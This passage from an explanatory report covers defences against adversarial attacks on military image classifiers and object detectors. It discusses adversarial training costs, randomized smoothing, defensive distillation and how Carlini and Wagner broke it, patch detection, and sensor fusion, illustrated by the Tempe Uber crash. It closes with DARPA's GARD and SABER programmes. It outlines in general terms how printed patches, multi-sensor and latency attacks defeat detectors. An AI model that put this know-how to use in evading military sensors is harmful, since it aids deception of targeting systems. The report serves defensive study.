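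Defended models are also less accurate when nobody attacks. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same design and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is probably too low because its baselines were trained with older recipes that have since been improved. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier scores 91.0%, 12.2 points above the most robust one, but those two differ in more than their training.

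Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attack cuts the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 91.0% to zero and the robust one's from 78.8% to 62.1%. If attackers alter a share p of the pictures, the ordinary model is right in 91.0 × (1 − p) per cent of cases and the robust one in 78.8 × (1 − p) + 62.1 × p per cent. The robust model therefore makes more mistakes overall when p is below about 16%. A commander might still prefer it, since an opponent will attack the pictures that matter most, such as those of a missile launcher.

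Further gains will be hard. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computing goes into training. People also reach only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because roughly a tenth no longer look like their labels. Matching people would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The human test was small, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from a fault in the benchmark, at least for pictures this tiny.

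Adversarial training also gives little protection against kinds of change not used in training. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with a ten-step attack kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 but only 11% at 32/255. Networks trained against faint changes to every pixel mostly failed when the GRS attack changed just 20 pixels, and a printed patch changes far more. The RobustBench rankings cover only classifiers, so they do not show how much accuracy a defended object detector would lose.

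### A guarantee, but a small one

Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first exact analysis. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the leading label wins with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change with an L2 norm smaller than R can alter the result, where

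R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the cloud of noisy copies. A change of size 0.32 shifts it by 0.32/0.25 = 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, the whole shift is directly towards the boundary between the two labels. The leading label then falls from 90% to 50% of the votes and the runner-up rises from 10% to 50%, a tie. After any smaller change, the leading label still wins, regardless of the network's internals or the attacker's method.

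The guaranteed L2 radius of 0.32 covers only tiny changes. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, the square root of which is 388. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by at most 0.32/388 within the guarantee, or about 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a fifth of one grey level, finer than an ordinary image file can store. Changing every value by 8/255, the budget in TNO's attack on military video, gives an L2 norm of 12.2, about 38 times the guaranteed radius. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 has a norm of 43.

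More noise raises σ but makes the copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes with a norm below 0.5. In 2022, a team led by Nicholas Carlini raised this to 71% by first cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise. Progress has since slowed. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) improved on that method by two percentage points on unaltered pictures and by less at larger radii. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports guaranteed correct answers for 92.0% of images at a radius of 1.25. Spread evenly, that is about 11 grey levels per pixel, which is more than for ImageNet mainly because the digit images are small.

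The votes also take time. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used 10,000 noisy copies to calculate each guaranteed radius, which would mean 300,000 network runs per second for video at 30 frames per second. A drone could classify with far fewer copies, but its guarantee would be weaker or absent. Smoothing therefore suits single pictures when an analyst has a large computer and time to wait. It protects against faint digital changes rather than paint.

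### Defensive distillation and how to test a defence

In 2015, Nicolas Papernot, Ananthram Swami and others proposed defensive distillation. The defender trains a first network while dividing its logits by a large number, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. This makes the probabilities less extreme, for example "70% carrier, 25% tank". The defender then uses them as labels to train a second network with the same division, and removes the division when the second network is in use.

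The second network was trained with its logits divided by 100, so it learned to make them large enough to compensate. When the division is removed, a margin of 8 between the right class and the next one becomes 800. The probability of the wrong class is then about e^−800, which the computer rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are also zero, so FGSM returns the original picture unchanged. In the first tests, the attack success rate on one network fell from 95% to under 0.5%.

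Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016 by computing the gradient from the logits, where it does not become zero. Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Distillation had only made the gradient hard to compute, a form of gradient masking, which also made early tests of one-step adversarial training misleading.

Published defences have repeatedly failed under stronger attacks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they studied, although most of the original papers had tried to test against informed attackers. In the late-2020 version of RobustBench, four published defences classified about 90% of unaltered pictures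 correctly, but only 0% to 1.4% under AutoAttack.

Testers therefore have to use adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence by an attacker who knows it. One simple check is to raise the budget until the attacker may change anything in the input. If accuracy does not fall to zero, the attack is faulty and the earlier scores mean little. According to RobustBench, adaptive tests are too slow to standardise, so the benchmark accepts only certain kinds of model. Even a good score there does not prove that a cleverer attack would fail.

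Swami's colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory reached a similar view. In AFCEA's *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article from about 2019, they explain that a brute-force white-box attack almost always succeeds given enough time. The laboratory therefore wanted general guarantees that need no advance knowledge of the attack. Swami added that the Army often has very little training data, a serious obstacle for a method that used 300 million pictures to reach 74%.

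### Finding patches and cleaning images

A computed patch often looks unlike anything else in the scene, which can make it detectable. One kind of detector looks for regions of high entropy, where pixel values vary so much that they are hard to predict. A typical patch has high entropy and a plain car roof has low entropy, but leaves and gravel also have high entropy. An attacker who knows about the check can compute a smoother patch, though it will be somewhat weaker.

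Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to outline patches pixel by pixel, then completed each outline to a full shape and blacked it out before the detector saw the picture. They tested the defence on COCO photographs and overhead images, and reported that it resisted adaptive attacks without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. It is less suited to military camouflage that covers a whole truck, because blacking out the pattern would hide the truck from the detector, while blacking out a sheet on the roof would leave the bonnet and windscreen visible.

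PatchCleanser (2021) can guarantee that some images will be classified correctly despite an adversarial patch, without having to detect the patch. It slides a mask across the image so that at least one position hides the whole patch, and classifies every masked version. If the predictions disagree, it applies a second mask to decide which one to trust. On ImageNet, it classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and guaranteed correct classification for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image at any position. The defender has to choose the largest patch size to protect against in advance, and larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the object.

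The clothes that hid two actors from Faster R-CNN exceed such limits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested them against nine defended models, and the attack succeeded at least about 65% of the time against each. Most of those defences assume a small patch on an otherwise normal picture, but a shirt and trousers cover most of a person.

Other defences blur, compress or round the whole image. Rounding to fewer brightness levels does little to remove a faint perturbation. Suppose the software rounds 256 levels to steps of 32 and the attacker has raised a pixel by 8. If pixel values are spread evenly, the rise pushes the pixel over a rounding boundary in a quarter of cases, and the rounded value then jumps by 32, so the average change is still 8. An attack on a model like the linear scorer, which adds up thousands of pixels, would therefore lose almost none of its effect.

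Zhang and colleagues at RAND proposed changing the image scale as a defence, because their printed patches worked only within a range of sizes. A defender could enlarge and shrink each frame, run a separate model at each scale, and combine the results. The team considered a patch "extremely unlikely" to succeed at every scale, but published no test of this. Shrinking a frame also blurs the vehicle, and an attacker can average over several scales when designing a patch, as the team did. The defence is more promising against a small patch on a large vehicle, because the vehicle can remain recognisable after losing enough detail to destroy the pattern.

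### Secret, shelved and shuffled models

RAND also measured the drawbacks of hiding a model. In one defence, which it calls shelving, the owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and puts one into service. If an opponent steals that model, the owner replaces it with one of the others.

On CIFAR-10, one model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy against an attacker with no inside knowledge, while three models each trained on a third of the data kept only 10% to 12%. Once stolen, the model trained on all the data kept 8%. Shelving spare models therefore gained 2 to 4 percentage points if the theft happened and lost 6 to 8 if it did not. Assuming 11% accuracy for the models trained on a third of the data, shelving raises expected accuracy only if the chance of theft exceeds about 70% and the owner notices the theft. RAND likewise advises the method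 only when a white-box attack is highly likely.

Training several models on the same data would avoid the loss, but judging by RAND's figures, it would achieve little. An attacker who had the training data and the model's design but not its weights still cut accuracy to 10%.

The team also tried scrambling the pixels in a secret order before classification. Attacks became "much less effective" however much the opponent knew about the model, though the report gives no accuracy under attack. Scrambling also caused a 20% drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures, because image networks recognise objects from neighbouring pixels and scrambling separates them. The loss would probably be larger for a detector, which must also report where the vehicle is. The defence works only while the pixel order stays secret.

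Keeping design details secret without these tricks costs less. According to an endnote in the report, revealing design details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in the experiment, and owners should weigh the cost of protecting them. The more realistic studies support secrecy more strongly, because TNO's perturbations lost most of their effect on another camera's detector and Bagley's patches failed on unseen models in the laboratory. An armed force loses part of this advantage if it builds on a detector that anyone can download.

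### Retraining, once someone notices

RAND concludes that an attack works only once if the other side discovers it, because defenders can then retrain the model, as the RAND team did with its radar reflectors. The report adds that an opponent who floods a system with false objects also supplies the images for retraining. Hidden vehicles provide no such images, and the main difficulty is finding them.

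Random checks of vehicles the detector did not flag can help detect an attack. In the earlier example of a thousand vehicles on one road, 10 of the 865 unflagged vehicles are hostile on a normal day, compared with 90 of 945 during the attack. Suppose soldiers stop 50 unflagged vehicles a day at random and raise an alarm if three or more are hostile. They would raise a false alarm on about 2% of normal days and have about an 87% chance of detecting the attack on its first day. The checks require 50 extra stops a day, but no knowledge of the attack or changes to the network.

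### Combining sensors

RAND prefers sensor fusion as a defence, arguing that attacks are generally limited to one kind of sensor. A printed patch on a launcher may fool a camera, but it does not change the launcher's radar echo or radio traffic. An opponent would have to deceive all three systems at once, which is much harder without access to the computers.

How much sensor fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera and two other sensors each flag 90% of hostile vehicles and 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors. An opponent then either hides vehicles from the camera, which cuts its detection rate to 10%, or makes the camera flag everything.

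| Rule | Hostile vehicles flagged, no attack | Hostile vehicles flagged, hidden from the camera | Harmless vehicles flagged, no attack | Harmless vehicles flagged, camera flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 90% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 99% | 14% | 100% |
| At least two of the three | 97% | 83% | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

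If a system with three sensors flags a vehicle whenever any one of them detects it, hiding from the camera achieves almost nothing, but an attacker who fools a single sensor can flood analysts with false alarms. Requiring all three sensors to agree prevents that flood, but hiding from the camera then works as well as it would against a camera alone. A majority vote, which requires two of the three, limits both attacks and is the obvious choice for an armed force that expects either.

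These numbers assume that the sensors fail independently, which is often untrue. Trees, for example, can both hide a vehicle from a camera and weaken its radar echo. The three sensors must also cover the same place at roughly the same time. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is right.

### How fusion failed in Tempe

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of bad sensor fusion with an accident that involved no attacker. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to RAND's summary of the official investigation, the camera detected her only two seconds before impact, but other sensors had detected her earlier.

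In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, Uber's software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. When the label was "other", it also treated her as stationary and predicted no path for her. It therefore never had enough history to detect that she was walking into the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision.

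RAND concludes that several sensors can fail at the same time on an unusual object, which would defeat a majority vote. It also concludes that fusion software should keep a running list of objects and match every new detection to it, whatever the label. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger, because the car had enough sensor data but discarded it. RAND notes that the software relied on whichever sensor reported at each moment instead of combining their data.

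The crash also suggests an attack that RAND does not discuss. Against software like Uber's, an opponent could erase a vehicle's track without hiding the vehicle, by using a pattern that made its label flicker between "truck", "building" and "other". Matching objects by position first would remove this weakness.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

RAND's claim that attacks are limited to one sensor was already doubtful when the report appeared in 2022. A year earlier, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues had changed the shape of roadside objects instead of their colours. Shape affects both the camera image and the laser measurements. The objects escaped detection by the fusion software of self-driving cars more than 90% of the time, and the team 3D-printed one and recorded it with real sensors.

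Attacking one sensor can be enough to mislead a system that combines several. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng and colleagues attacked six systems that use both a camera and lidar, with patches that affected only the camera. In one test, the patches lowered mean average precision (mAP) from 0.824 to 0.353. These systems merge data from both sensors in the middle layers of one network, so false camera features can corrupt correct lidar data. Using a separate model for each sensor and voting on their outputs is less accurate in some conditions, but it confines the damage to the attacked sensor's model.

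Newer attacks target both sensors together. In digital tests, the 2026 pattern did this against paired visible and infrared cameras. None of these attacks involved radar images or intercepted signals, the other two sources in RAND's scenario. Fusing sources this different therefore remains the best-supported defence against a painted or printed pattern. Fusing a colour camera with a thermal camera gives less protection than it appears to.

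### Keeping the system on time

Defences against inputs that slow the system rely more on the software around the network than on the network itself. Developers can cap the number of tracks as well as the number of boxes. With at most 300 of each, the tracker would compare 90,000 pairs per frame, a thirtieth of the number in the flooding example. These limits are easy to test because a developer can time the software on the largest permitted number of boxes, without needing an attack.

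Capping the number of tracks has the same drawback as capping the number of boxes, because confident false objects can crowd out real ones. Giving established tracks priority over new ones would protect a carrier that the tracker was already following, but a vehicle that arrived during the attack might not be tracked.

Adversarial training can make detectors produce fewer false boxes. *Can't Slow me Down*, from 2024, trains detectors on latency attacks, concentrating on parts of the picture without objects, where such attacks create most of their boxes. It also adjusts the training to the processor's capacity. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer that a drone might carry, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. As with other adversarial training, the detectors lose some accuracy on normal pictures.

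Latency attacks are also easier to notice than missed vehicles, because the computer records how long each frame takes to process. If that time rises suddenly, the system can warn the crew immediately and save the frames for retraining.

### What military programmes have tested

The largest military effort on defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2019. It paid universities and companies to develop defences and set up common tests for them. *Segment and Complete* came out of this programme. GARD also supported Armory, software for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defences that anyone can download.

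Another GARD product was APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, at various distances, angles and light levels. The patches targeted three detectors. They could sometimes make a detector report a chosen object, even in uncontrolled conditions and occasionally without access to the model, but such attacks were hard to keep working. This agrees with RAND's experience with the Jeep. The photographs show civilian settings, and GARD published no comparable results for a fielded military system.

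In 2024, DARPA began passing the GARD tools to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, where a version of the IBM toolbox is now part of a testing kit for military models. DARPA moved from defences to attacks on complete systems. *SABER*, the page for its next programme, explains that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown" because researchers usually test attacks in simulation or under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings.

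DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month, four-stage programme to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team is to attack ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, said that DARPA wants to learn how an opponent could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

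SABER's design addresses several gaps in earlier research. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. The red team has to consider effects on more than one of these sensors. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about each system to see how much that information matters, which RAND could test only on CIFAR-10. Hacking specialists may join those who make physical patterns, so the exercises could compare painting a vehicle with hacking a data link.

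DARPA's public descriptions of SABER contain no results, and an armed force has good reason to keep such results secret. A published figure for how often a pattern hid a vehicle from a real drone would help people defend other systems, but it would also help an opponent choose an attack.
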